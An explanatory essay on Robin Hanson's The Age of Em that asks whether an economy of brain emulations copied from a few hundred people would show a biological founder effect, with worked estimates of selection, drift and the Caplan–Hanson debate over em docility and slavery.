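# The founder effect in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em: a population of minds copied from a few hundred people

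## Why most emulated minds would be copies of a few hundred people

A brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces the signal processing of a particular human brain, and with it that person's memories and habits. Nobody has yet made one from a human. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) asked how the economy would change if ems became cheap and anyone with spare hardware could run another copy. He concluded that ems would take over nearly all jobs and number in the many billions, perhaps trillions. He expects most of them to descend from about a thousand people, according to the book, or "a few hundred" when he talks about it.

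An em's original is the human whose brain was scanned to create it. A clan is all the ems descended from one original, whether directly or as copies of copies. In biology, a founder effect is the lasting difference between a population and its source that arises when a small, unrepresentative group starts the population. A workforce of billions of ems with a thousand originals seems similar. Whether the comparison holds depends on why there are so few originals, and Hanson's reasons are almost all economic.

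### The scenario and its assumptions

To make an em, technicians would scan a brain finely enough to record the features and connections of its cells, then run a computer model with the same features and connections. They would not need to know how the brain thinks. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an early essay on the scenario, compares the work to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program.

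The book also makes assumptions about what owners could do with an em. They could copy it exactly, so that both copies remember the same past and then diverge. They could run it faster or slower, at a cost roughly proportional to speed, and Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human. They could make only a limited set of "tweaks" to its mind, because brains are too complex and too poorly understood to redesign. If engineers could rebuild or blend minds at will, it would hardly matter whose brain they had started from. Hanson also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and no global agreement to limit copying.

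Hanson expected ems within roughly a century, and he expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived. He based the second expectation partly on an informal survey, which he described on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. He had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. The median answer was 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, reaching human level would take two to four centuries. He also argued that if ems remained the best workers for only a substantial fraction of tasks, his analysis would still apply to those tasks, and other software would do the rest.

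AI has advanced faster than that timetable. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, while no one has yet emulated a human brain. Of the two forecasters in Patel's (2026) *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, one gives a median date of 2040 for full automation and the other expects superintelligence in 2027. Hanson (2026) nonetheless presented his scenario again in *The Age of EM*, a talk for the Foresight Institute. His argument about clans is best read as a conditional claim about who the ems would be if ems came first.

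### How one lawyer becomes a profession

The best contract lawyer in the world has only so many hours, so most clients hire somebody else, and even the hundred-thousandth best lawyer finds work. Copying removes that limit. In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an upload (his word for an em at the time) who practises contract law and is indifferent to being copied. When somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. The copy can also borrow the price of its computer and body and repay the loan from its wages. She and her copies keep accepting such offers until the wage falls to the lowest they would work for. Only a few uploads like her, enough that they cannot collude, are needed to lower the wage of every contract lawyer. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, many of the old ones are out of work, and she and her copies make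 up a large fraction of the profession.

Hanson estimates that by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs, with 1,000 useful tweaks available, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. In a passage that fellow economist Bryan Caplan quoted in his Econlib review, Hanson adds that most of the extra pay for being clever or healthy disappears, because the most skilled ems can be as plentiful as any other kind.

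A mediocre em has little room to compete by accepting lower pay, as a mediocre human worker can, because it needs the same hardware as a brilliant em and pay is already close to the cost of that hardware. Hanson gives the example of firms that now hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers cost more. With ems, he argues, these firms would shift towards lawyers.

Training costs also favor making many copies of a few people. Hanson told Gizmodo that once a single em has been trained in law, copying it can produce a billion good lawyers. As with software, the initial outlay is large and each additional copy costs very little. If training a specialist costs a million dollars, it adds one dollar to the cost of each worker in a clan of a million copies, but a thousand dollars in a clan of a thousand. A large clan can therefore undercut a small one even if their originals were equally able.

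Some originals would also have an advantage that has little to do with ability. Hanson argued in 1994 that if scanning cost far more than copying, or if hardware was already so cheap that the earliest uploads could run very fast, the first few would gain experience, lower their costs and prove their value before rivals arrived. A delay in developing uploads would increase this advantage, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. Many of the first uploads might not be among the world's ablest workers. Hanson thought they might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of later revival, if the law made it easier to experiment on their brains.

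The book gives people scanned early an advantage, but not necessarily a lasting one. The first scans destroy the brain and come from people at the peak of their careers, while later scans come from young people, who learn better. Hanson does not settle whether the young can overtake the incumbents. If they cannot, which clans are largest will depend less on ability and partly on who happened to be available for the first scans. He advises readers who want to found a large clan to be either very productive or at the ideal young age with great promise when the era begins.

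Familiarity then favours clans that are already common. An employer who has worked with forty copies of John has a good idea what the next one will be like, so an em from an obscure clan is riskier to hire. Hanson compares this to the life of foragers, who dealt mainly with people they had known for years. In the book, the top clans each go by a single name, know each other very well and discriminate against rarer ones. He has suggested that being one of the few hundred "types" that most people know well could bring substantial advantages. This is the only step in the argument that includes a number close to "a few hundred", and the number is a guess about how many characters people can keep in mind, not how many talented people there are.

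Hanson identified some of the forces against this concentration early on. Copies of one person think alike, which may hurt them in trades that prize creativity, though he thought a standard product might be an asset in contract law. Most jobs also have to be learned partly by watching co-workers, which slows any takeover by copies of a few people. The Age of Em also briefly considers variations in which laws restrict copying or many more clans are viable.

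### The best of ten billion

While revising the book for its 2018 paperback, Hanson calculated how much better the top originals would be than everyone else in a blog post, *Boost For Being Best*. He treats ability at a task as normally distributed and draws 10 billion people at random. About two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation (SD) of the average. The best of the 10 billion is about 6.4 SD above average. The second best is on average 0.147 SD behind the best, the third a further 0.075 behind, and the fourth a further 0.05.

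He converts SDs into output using the distribution of wages, which is roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the wage roughly follows a normal curve. Each extra SD therefore multiplies output by the same factor. By his figures, the best person is four to five times as productive as the median person, which implies a factor of roughly 1.25 per SD. The gaps at the top are then small, with the best person a little over 3 per cent ahead of the second best and 5 per cent ahead of the third.

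*Boost For Being Best* estimates what the best clan could gain from its lead. Even under the harshest competition, that clan can charge for the difference between its productivity and the runner-up's. If ems are most productive at a 70-hour week, this lets each member take about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day. If the top two clans collude against the third, their members get 30 and 10 extra minutes respectively. Hanson thinks these figures are too low, partly because most real traits have thicker tails than the normal curve, so the best are further apart.

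The same arithmetic applies further down the ranking. The 300th best person stands at about 5.4 SD, one SD below the best, and produces about a fifth less than the best. The 1,000th stands at 5.2 SD and produces about a quarter less, and the 10,000th stands at about 4.75 SD and produces about a third less. Output declines smoothly, with no sudden drop at 300 or 1,000.

So the bell curve of talent does not by itself determine the number of clans. In the strictest version of the model, pay exactly equals hardware cost and employers care only about output, so a 3 per cent lead is enough for one clan to supply every worker in a given job. If pay is instead at the top of Hanson's band, four times the hardware cost, a clan that produces a third less than the best still covers its costs comfortably, and a single line of work would have room for 10,000 clans or more.

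The variety of jobs can narrow the range. The best programmer is unlikely to be the best nurse, and if several hundred kinds of work each had a different champion, there would be several hundred large clans. But that count depends on how finely employers divide up work and how often a gifted generalist who retrains can beat a natural specialist, and the calculation includes neither factor.

### Clans as brands

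Hanson guesses that a few clans would dominate each occupation, as a few firms dominate a product category. His data on product categories covered the market shares of 506 food brands in a large urban market in the American Southwest and 665 sporting-goods brands across the United States, excluding brands with less than 1 per cent of their category.

The tail power measures how quickly large items become rare as size increases. Nations, cities and firms today have a power of about one, which means that each range of sizes holds a similar share of the total. Mid-sized cities together, for example, have about as many people as the largest ones. When the power is below one, the largest items hold most of the total. The power was below one in 83 per cent of the 48 product categories that gave a statistically significant estimate, but no brand in the data held more than 75 per cent of its market.

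Clans should resemble brands more than surnames because their members would be organised as well as related. People named Smith succeed or fail separately, but a clan can share a reputation, police its members and bargain as a unit. Its members would therefore tend to succeed or fail together, and this correlation lets a group grow very large.

Hanson infers from the brand data that firms do badly when they handle too many categories at once, so the firms that dominate one category do not dominate them all. The comparison with clans is weak here, because it is less clear that a clan would face the same penalty. A copy who retrains as an accountant takes nothing away from the copies who stay in law. If clans can spread across occupations more easily than firms spread across products, the whole economy would be more concentrated than the brand figures suggest.

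Hanson guessed that probably no clan would make up more than a third of the whole em world. This limit is loose, since three clans of equal size would satisfy it. A simple count of clans also overstates variety when their sizes are unequal. The effective number of clans, meaning the number of equal-sized clans that would be just as diverse, could be far below a thousand.

### A few dozen, a few hundred, a thousand

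Both the estimate and what it measures have changed over the years. In 1994 Hanson wrote that billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost all the labour niches. That figure came from his argument about early scans, which assumed costly scanning or very cheap hardware, and was not a forecast of how many people would be good enough.

In the book's *Introduction*, most ems are copies of "the thousand humans best suited for em jobs". Hanson's online summary instead uses the number for wages, most of which go to the 1,000 most productive clans. In July 2016, a month after publication, he said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that most ems are copies of "the best few hundred humans", and he used much the same words on The Jim Rutt Show some years later. Both figures were in use at the same time, so the difference isn't a trend, and both look like round numbers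 for "very few out of ten billion".

In Hanson's scenario, many more people could be uploaded than the few hundred, perhaps as many as a thousand, whose copies would do most of the work. The *Reason* review *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reported the same range but took it to be the total number of brains that anyone would upload. Wages collapse once roughly a thousand competitors have been scanned, but scanning could continue long afterwards. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that a person could upload, decline to be copied and become effectively immortal. Millions of people might do so, and each would count as a clan of one.

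A clan's share of ems can also differ from its share of wages. An em that runs a thousand times as fast as a human costs about a thousand times as much to run as one at human speed, and it has to earn enough to cover that cost. A clan of fast managers could therefore earn a great deal with few members. At any moment most ems would be spurs, copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire, so a clan's headcount would vary widely with how freely it used them. "Most" also need only mean more than half, so it could describe a population in which a thousand clans earn 55 per cent of the wages or one in which they earn 99 per cent.

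In the chapter *Variations*, Hanson expects the top few clans to slowly increase their share of jobs and capital over the em era. He gives three causes: new tweaks, experience showing which clans suit which jobs, and random drift in how much capital each clan owns. Drift would enlarge some clans and shrink others whatever their members were like.

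## What a founder effect is, and whether copied minds would show one

Biologists use the word drift for a similar kind of luck, which changes how common a gene variant, or allele, is in a population. Some carriers of an allele happen to leave many children and others none, so the allele spreads or dwindles even if it makes no difference to survival. These accidents nearly cancel out in a large population, but in a small one they can remove an allele altogether, or leave everyone with it, within a few generations.

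A founder effect occurs when a new population differs from its parent population because of who happened to start it. The biologist Ernst Mayr described it in 1942, in a passage that Tim Tyler quotes in *The Founder Selection Effect*. Mayr wrote that founders carry "only a very small proportion of the variability of the parent population". One of his examples was the reef heron, which can be grey or white. Over most of its range, 10 to 30 per cent of the birds are white. On the Marquesas Islands and in New Zealand, two outposts of the range, all of them are grey, while on the Tuamotu Islands half are white. Mayr thought the genes of the first arrivals very probably explained the difference. This explanation doesn't require either colour to suit its islands better, and the outposts differ from the rest of the range in opposite directions, as one would expect from chance.

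A population bottleneck, in which most of a population dies and everyone born later descends from the survivors, can have the same genetic result without anybody moving. *Founder Effects in Hereditary Hemorrhagic Telangiectasia*, an article on an inherited blood-vessel disorder, counts both kinds of event as causes of founder effects. It adds that drift can make an allele even more common soon afterwards, and that inbreeding can do so later. An em economy would be closer to the heron example than to a bottleneck, since scanning a few hundred people would start a new population while leaving the existing population of billions in place.

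### Pingelap and the Ashkenazi bottleneck

In about 1775 a typhoon struck Pingelap, an atoll in Micronesia, and famine followed. Seppa's *Gene mutation for color blindness found* puts the number of survivors at 20, while *Health and Diet among People Living in an Isolated Area* gives about 30, out of roughly 1,000 before the storm. One of the surviving men apparently carried a faulty copy of CNGB3, the gene that *Genetic basis of total colourblindness among the Pingelapese islanders* (2000) identified as the cause of the islanders' achromatopsia. People with two faulty copies see no colour, have poor eyesight and find bright light hard to bear, but people with only one see normally. Seppa reports that about 5 per cent of the islanders have the condition, while *Pingelapese achromatopsia* (Ben Simon, Abraham and Melamed, 2004) gives 6 to 10 per cent. Elsewhere, between one in 20,000 and one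 in 50,000 people have it.

The typhoon accounts for only part of this. One carrier among twenty survivors means one faulty copy in 40, or 2.5 per cent. If the islanders then paired at random, about one child in 1,600 would inherit two faulty copies. The faulty allele must have a frequency of roughly 22 to 32 per cent for 5 to 10 per cent of people to have two copies, so its frequency rose about tenfold after the typhoon. The condition has no obvious advantage, so the most likely cause is drift in the small generations that followed, and marriages between relatives would have added cases.

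The Ashkenazi Jewish founding group was closer in size to Hanson's "few hundred". Geneticists sequenced 128 complete Ashkenazi genomes and measured the long stretches of DNA that pairs of people shared. Mixing breaks up these stretches with each generation, so long ones are evidence of a recent shared ancestor. The lengths fit a bottleneck of about 350 people, 25 to 32 generations ago, followed by rapid growth. That figure is an effective size, meaning the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would have the same amount of genetic drift. The actual number of people was probably larger.

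Some harmful alleles became common as a result. *BRCA1/2 potential founder variants in the Jordanian population* lists Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal disorder of the nervous system, among the classic examples. Yet the population did not become genetically uniform. The Ashkenazi genomes had slightly more variation than a comparison group of Flemish ones, probably because the founders had mixed European and Middle Eastern ancestry.

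### What 300 random founders would keep

Geneticists measure diversity partly by heterozygosity, which NIMBioS's *Population Bottlenecks* defines as the proportion of individuals with two different alleles at a given place in the genome. Three hundred people carry 600 copies of each gene. If the next generation draws on those copies at random, the two copies a person inherits have a 1 in 600 chance of coming from the same founding copy. Otherwise, they are as likely to differ as two copies in the original population. In general, N founders preserve 1 − 1/(2N) of the heterozygosity. For 300 founders that is 99.8 per cent, and even for two it is 75 per cent.

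The number of different alleles falls more easily. N founders lose an allele of frequency p only if none of their 2N copies of the gene is that allele, and *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* gives the probability of this as (1 − p) to the power 2N.

| Frequency of the allele | Chance that 20 founders lose it | Chance that 300 lose it | Chance that 1,000 lose it |
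|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 0.2% | almost nil |
| 0.1% | 96% | 55% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 94% | 82% |

A few hundred random founders therefore lose mainly rare variants. Any rare variant that a founder carries immediately becomes more common. If one person in 5,000 carries one copy of an allele, its frequency is 0.01 per cent. A single copy among 300 founders raises that to 0.17 per cent.

Losing rare alleles can limit a population's later evolution. *Ne Does Not Provide Sufficient Information on Allelic Variation* summarises an argument by Allendorf and colleagues that heterozygosity predicts how well a population can evolve in the short term, while the number of alleles it starts with limits how far it can eventually evolve. In their example, imaginary bird populations are under pressure to fly further. One improves quickly but never reaches the endurance it needs, because it lacks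 some of the necessary alleles.

The speed of regrowth matters too. In 1975 Masatoshi Nei, Takeo Maruyama and Ranajit Chakraborty modelled populations that fell to two or ten individuals and then either doubled each generation or grew by about a tenth. According to Memorial University's *Effect of Bottlenecks on heterozygosity*, only slow growth from two individuals severely reduced heterozygosity, because every generation with fewer than ten members is in effect another bottleneck. By the 1 − 1/(2N) rule, applied to each generation in turn, a population that starts with ten founders and keeps doubling retains about 90 per cent of its original heterozygosity. One that starts with two retains about 58 per cent if it keeps doubling and about 5 per cent if it grows slowly. If an em workforce grew from a few hundred to billions as fast as factories could build hardware, the growth itself would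 reduce its diversity very little.

### How copying differs from breeding

Hanson's 1994 essay describes evolution among uploads as Darwinian and "asexual", but it does not call anything a founder effect, and nobody else seems to have applied the term to ems. The closest it comes is predicting that the dominant values would soon be those of "the few initial uploads with the most extreme values", the ones willing to work for the lowest wages. A few founders would then shape the whole population, but this would be selection rather than a founder effect, because the values that spread would also be the reason those founders succeeded.

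The usual definition of a founder effect does not include selection. *BRCA1/2 potential founder variants in the Jordanian population* describes a founder population as one that starts with individuals "randomly withdrawn" from an ancestral one. Em founders, by contrast, would be a "tiny hand-picked sub-sample" of humanity, as Caplan puts it in his Econlib review.

Animal founders are often unrepresentative because of selection as well as chance. Tyler uses the term "founder selection effect" for cases in which a barrier sorts the migrants, so that the first animals to reach an island may be the best swimmers, or the fattest. *Variable jackpot individuals provide most alleles for repeated, rapid adaptation to freshwater* describes marine sticklebacks that adapted to three freshwater lakes. Most of the founding fish did badly, and a few "jackpot" fish supplied most of the alleles suited to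 fresh water. The researchers think both chance and selection reduced the numbers. A few hundred originals whose copies win most of the jobs would be much like the jackpot fish.

Besides selection, living conditions could also explain an unusual population without a founder effect. Mayr thought small founding groups helped to explain why islands have so many dwarf, giant and oddly coloured races. Tyler objects, in *The Real Founder Effect*, that island species also face less competition than their mainland ancestors did, which could let them change whoever the founders were. Similarly, if ems worked harder than humans, the reason might be the choice of originals or the fact that ems earned barely enough to pay for their hardware.

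The sticklebacks are a poor guide to what would happen next among ems. Their useful alleles spread quickly because jackpot fish mated with ordinary ones, and the offspring combined genes from both. Copying an em involves no such reshuffling, which geneticists call recombination, and Hanson's limited tweaks are no substitute for it. In 1994 he suggested that learning to merge distinct copies could end the upload era. Until such merging is possible, copying cannot combine one clan's patience with another's inventiveness in a single em.

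Copied minds would not mate, so there would be no inbreeding. The Pingelap allele caused colour blindness when a child received it from both parents. Every copy of a carrier would have the carrier's normal sight, but a trait that the original did show would appear in every copy from the start.

An em population can also lose rare kinds of people more easily. A breeding population can produce a rare kind of person again by recombining common alleles, but an em population has only the kinds of people who founded it. Each founder therefore counts as one draw, instead of two for the two copies of each gene. Three hundred random founders would have a 5 per cent chance of missing a kind of person who makes up one in 100 people, and a 74 per cent chance of missing one who makes up one in 1,000.

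Copying preserves combinations that breeding would break up. Gwern Branwen's essay *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* discusses emergenesis, the idea that some traits, perhaps including leadership or genius, depend on a whole set of genes at once. The children of someone with such a trait inherit only half the set and seldom have the trait, but cloning could repeat the whole set thousands of times. Emulation would go further by copying the person's memories too.

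Those memories add to what a founder can pass on. An em copy starts with its original's native language, training and grudges, and with anything the line of copies has learned since. A good teacher in one original's childhood could influence millions of workers. Hanson expected copying to transmit values far more reliably than parents do. New variety would have to come mostly from experience, as it does from mutation in biology. After the first round of selection, he thought, values could evolve only as fast as they drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

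Because copies inherit experience, employers can also narrow the line of descent within a clan repeatedly. Suppose a firm trains 100 copies of a lawyer for a year, picks the best and makes a million copies of her. All million remember the same year, and the other 99 trainees leave no descendants. The best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's mean, although that gap may be small because the copies parted only a year earlier. The firm chose her for her legal skill, but her copies also inherit any bad habits she picked up during training.

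Copying an em for one skill also copies the rest of its mind. Geneticists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a neutral allele spreads because it sits next to a useful one on a chromosome. Recombination eventually separates the two alleles, but nothing separates an em's skill from its other traits. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would also favour groups of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In that case, whole branches of a clan might spread or die out together.

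Unlike an island, an em economy could keep adding newcomers by scanning more people. Hanson also expected uploads to store backups, so somebody could restart a clan that had lost all its jobs. Few kinds of people would have to disappear permanently. But a clan that started late would have to take work from clans with an early lead, and a scan that nobody wants to copy adds only one em to a population of billions.

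### How far luck could move the average

An employer who copies the best contract lawyer in the world also gets her taste in music, and employers have no reason to prefer one taste to another. Traits that don't affect who gets copied are in effect drawn at random from humanity. How far that draw can move the average em depends on the number of clans and how unequal they are in size.

The effective number of clans captures both. It is one divided by the sum of the clans' squared population shares. That sum is the chance that two ems picked at random belong to the same clan. Its square root is the typical gap, in SDs, between the average em and the average human on an unrelated trait. Luck produces a larger gap about a third of the time. With 300 equal clans, the effective number is 300 and the typical gap is 0.06 SD, which hardly anyone would notice.

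Suppose instead, as an illustration, that the sizes of the 300 clans are proportional to 1/rank, so that the second clan is half as large as the first and the third is a third as large. City and firm sizes follow this pattern, which has a tail power of one. The largest clan then has 16 per cent of all ems and the top ten have 47 per cent. The effective number is about 24, and the typical gap is 0.2 SD. A gap of that size would put the average em at the 58th or 42nd percentile of humans. Across twenty unrelated traits, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one average moves by more than 0.4 SD. If the person copied to make the largest clan were afraid of heights, 16 per cent of ems would start out with the same fear.

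A single occupation could be more lopsided. If its clans' sizes follow 1/rank squared (a tail power of one half), the largest clan has 61 per cent of the jobs. The effective number of clans is about 2.5, and the typical gap rises to 0.6 SD, which would put the average worker at the 74th or 26th human percentile. Two occupations with different clans would typically differ by about 0.9 SD on a trait irrelevant to both jobs. Lawyers might be far more talkative than accountants only because of which people were copied most. Across the whole economy, such differences would partly cancel out.

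Both patterns are illustrations, since nobody knows how large the clans would be, but they allow a rough comparison between luck and selection. In the 1/rank case, the average em's original would be about 6 SD above the human mean in the ability that employers selected for. A trait that correlates at only 0.1 with that ability would then shift by about 0.6 SD in a predictable direction, which is three times the typical effect of luck. Luck would matter more than selection only for traits with a correlation below about 0.03, or below about 0.1 in the lopsided occupation.

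This comparison assumes that weak correlations among ordinary people still hold among the best few hundred in ten billion, which would be hard to check. It also assumes that ability decides who gets copied. If the first few dozen uploads filled most of the jobs, as Hanson thought possible in 1994, the people they were copied from might be much less than 6 standard deviations above average, and luck would explain more of what ems had in common.

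## What the most copied people would be like

Hanson predicts the personality of ems by asking which traits go with high productivity today. If firms mostly copy very productive people, those traits will be more common among ems than among humans. According to Hanson's online summary, ems would tend to rise early and to be smart, conscientious, gritty, mindful, agreeable, extraverted, married, religious and not neurotic. He thinks they would be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. In the book's introduction he calls most of them "very able focused workaholics" who love their jobs, though he expects almost all to stay near the range of human variation.

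Some of these traits would become more common whoever the originals were. Most working ems would have lived for 50 subjective years or more, and people tend to become more agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic, as they age. Hanson also thinks near-subsistence wages would bring back the values of farming societies, including religion. *rituali e religione* (broncobilli, 2016) collects the book's passages on this subject. Hanson cites research in which religious people earn more and commit less crime, which would favour religious originals. But he adds that more religious regions are less innovative, so ems could turn out less religious than humans if innovation matters enough.

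### Performance and pay

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits: conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, generally find a correlation of about 0.2 between conscientiousness and job performance. The correlations for the other four traits are closer to 0.1 in size, and the one for neuroticism is negative. The directions match Hanson's list, but the correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.2 means conscientiousness accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in performance.

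"Smart" is the best-supported item. Estimates of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance range from about 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how researchers correct for employers having already screened out weak applicants.

The correlations between personality traits and earnings are mostly 0.1 or smaller. Agreeable people do slightly better at work but earn slightly less. They may bargain less hard, or spend time on tasks for which colleagues get the credit. The performance studies also usually rely on supervisors' ratings, and supervisors may like people who are easy to work with.

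The value of a trait also depends on the job. *Personality Psychology and Economics* (Almlund, Duckworth and colleagues, 2011) discusses personality in terms of comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they do relatively well. Introverts tend to do poorly in sales, for instance, but an introvert could still found a large clan of programmers.

Marriage, religion and early rising overlap with the five traits. *Godless Owls, Devout Larks* (Gorgol and colleagues, 2023) linked both religiosity and conscientiousness to a preference for mornings. Early rising may go with productivity only because conscientious people get up early, but firms that copied productive people would still get early risers. Marriage is less certain to carry over to ems. If people marry partly because they are doing well, copying successful people would not by itself make ems marry, and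 in Hanson's 1994 example the original keeps her spouse while the copy starts without one.

### How far selection would move the average

If firms chose the 300 most productive of 8 billion people, and productivity followed a normal curve, those 300 would average about 5.5 standard deviations above the human mean. Their average on a related trait would shift by about 5.5r standard deviations, where r is the trait's correlation with productivity. They would differ very little from each other in productivity, but they would keep about 1 − 0.97r² of the usual variance in the related trait.

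| Correlation with productivity | Average among the 300 | Variance kept | Founders below the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.6 SD | 99% | 29% |
| 0.2 | +1.1 SD | 96% | 13% |
| 0.3 | +1.7 SD | 91% | 4% |
| 0.5 | +2.8 SD | 76% | under 0.1% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the average founder would be more conscientious than about 87 per cent of humans. Yet the founders would differ in conscientiousness almost as much as 300 randomly chosen people do, and about one in eight would be less conscientious than the average human. For mental ability, correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 imply average IQs of about 125 and 142. Selection can move the average a long way and still leave the founders varied, because any one trait explains only a small part of why someone is extraordinarily productive.

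The calculation, like the earlier comparison of selection with luck, assumes that the correlations hold at the extreme. If conscientiousness stops helping beyond some point, the shift would be smaller. If extraordinary output requires several traits at once, the founders would be more alike than the table suggests.

Whether founders would be more or less agreeable than most people depends on the choice of measure. The average founder would be at the 71st percentile of humans in agreeableness if the correlation is 0.1, as it is for rated performance, but at the 29th if it is −0.1, as is plausible for pay.

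Poultry breeders have faced a similar choice, according to a passage quoted in Putanumonit's *Cooperation is for winners* (2019). The hens that laid the most eggs did so by attacking their neighbours and taking the most resources. When breeders bred only from these hens, the descendants injured and killed each other so often that total production fell unless their beaks and claws were trimmed. In the 1980s breeders began choosing whole hen houses by their total output, so any drop in laying that a hen caused in others counted against her.

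Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams that work and retire together. If firms choose teams by their joint output, someone who gets ahead at colleagues' expense would be a poor choice to copy. That supports his prediction of agreeable ems better than individual earnings do.

### Willingness to be copied

In the 1994 essay, Hanson argued that the most copied people would accept low pay and value life even when it is hard, so ability alone would not be enough to found a large clan. By low pay he meant low pay per unit of output, so an em who works twice as fast can ask for twice the hourly wage.

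Hanson also expects people who don't see a copy's end as death to become more common, because they can take more risks that are worthwhile on average. He imagines a venture that might pay off handsomely, but in which the copy will most likely run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse to make such a copy because they would regard its end as death. Others would think of it as much like forgetting a party after drinking too much.

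People who are reluctant to be copied would become less common, but those who simply like having many copies would multiply at first and then run short of wealth. Hanson expects that, over many rounds of copying, selection would favour whatever values bring a lineage the best long-term return on its investments, including those in skills and leisure. Spending on "frills" that don't add to productivity would disappear. He thought the desire for children might be the hardest value to change.

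Selection for these attitudes could make the founders more alike than selection for traits only weakly correlated with productivity. A slightly careless person can still be an outstanding lawyer, but refusing to be copied rules a person out as a founder. Being choosy about attitudes would also reduce output less than one might expect. Suppose only one person in 1,000 would accept the terms, and willingness is unrelated to ability. Firms then choose from 8 million people instead of 8 billion, and their best 300 average about 4.2 SD above the mean instead of 5.5. If each SD multiplies output by roughly 1.25, as in Hanson's wage calculation, each founder would produce only about a quarter less.

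In the essay, Hanson also predicted that investors would look for people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because these people would be the most likely to repay their loans. He feared that someone might try to change an em's values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, rerunning the experiment from the same starting point each time. He did not advocate this, and he suspected human values were varied enough to make it unnecessary.

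### Would employers copy the most docile people?

In his June 2016 review of the book, Caplan objected that Hanson often reasons from how typical humans behave while expecting firms to copy a tiny, unusual group. He asked why firms would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. The following month he set out his case as five premises and concluded that a large majority of ems would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

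He assumes that most people, and so most legal systems, would not regard ems as human. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he adds that people would treat ems more like videogame characters than like animals. He also assumes that humans would initially control which brains they copied and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, he argues, these humans would follow their own interests.

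In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson answers that because the first scans are destructive, the people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. He expects the first originals to be well-paid volunteers in a world that forbids slavery. The first founders are therefore unlikely to be unusually submissive, but this doesn't protect their later copies. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson accepts that attitudes could change, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive enslaved em could fill a whole sector. Whether slavery was profitable would then matter much more than how few people had volunteered.

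Caplan's third and fourth premises are about whether treating ems as slaves would be profitable. He argues that the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that owners don't know what each worker can do. An owner who threatens to kill everybody below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90 per cent of the workforce. With ems, the owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then demand the same from every other copy on pain of torture.

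In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work. People who have to be creative, show initiative or persuade others need different incentives. His review of the history of slavery supports this. Owners fully controlled people who rowed galleys, dug silver or picked cotton, but often gave those in complex jobs some discretion and a share of the income. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some statements in the review were "simply wrong" and others open to dispute.

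In his rejoinder, Caplan points out that research on motivation mostly covers workers who are free to quit. His counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists feared execution and worked quickly on a very complex problem. Hanson notes that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was generally unproductive, and Caplan answers that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. The nuclear programme shows that frightened people can do difficult work. It doesn't show that fear made them better at it, and American scientists who could resign had built a bomb four years earlier.

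An owner would also learn less from trial copies in some jobs than in others. In a comment on Caplan's review, Hanson says that many workers learn over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. A lawyer who has spent five years with one client knows things that no trial copy knew, so the owner would have trouble telling whether she was holding back.

Caplan's last premise is that human control would persist, because owners would select ems for docility as farmers do with livestock. He says docile slaves are more profitable because nobody has to spend resources on frightening them. Hanson found that psychologists group docility with being submissive, dependent and pliant, and that this cluster correlates most strongly with neuroticism, but also with agreeableness and low openness. Selecting for docility would therefore tend to give owners more neurotic workers, the opposite of what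 Hanson predicts. Of the three traits, he thinks only agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs. He found no data on how docility affected slave prices in the American South, but buyers there did pay more for slaves whom the seller guaranteed not to run away, a trait close to docility.

In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson adds that docility would matter more than other qualities only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, in which case free workers would have a large advantage over slaves. His argument works if free ems can compete, but would be weaker if the law let humans own every em.

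Owners could want docile workers even if the most productive people were not typically docile. By the earlier arithmetic, an owner who chose only the most docile person in every 1,000 would lose about a quarter of each worker's output, or about a third if docility had a −0.1 correlation with productivity. An owner who paid no wages could easily absorb that loss if free ems earned four times the cost of their hardware, but if free ems earned little more than that cost, they could undersell the docile ones. This supports Hanson's view that low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery.

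Caplan estimated that if he was right about docility, at least 90 per cent of the book's details were wrong. After Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, Caplan lowered the figure to 80 per cent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 19 usable judgements, 12 of them (63 per cent) against the book. Half of those 12 came from Caplan's view that ems would be robot-like, and without them the figure would have been 31 per cent. On this small sample, nearly a third of the book's claims depended on the founders' personalities.

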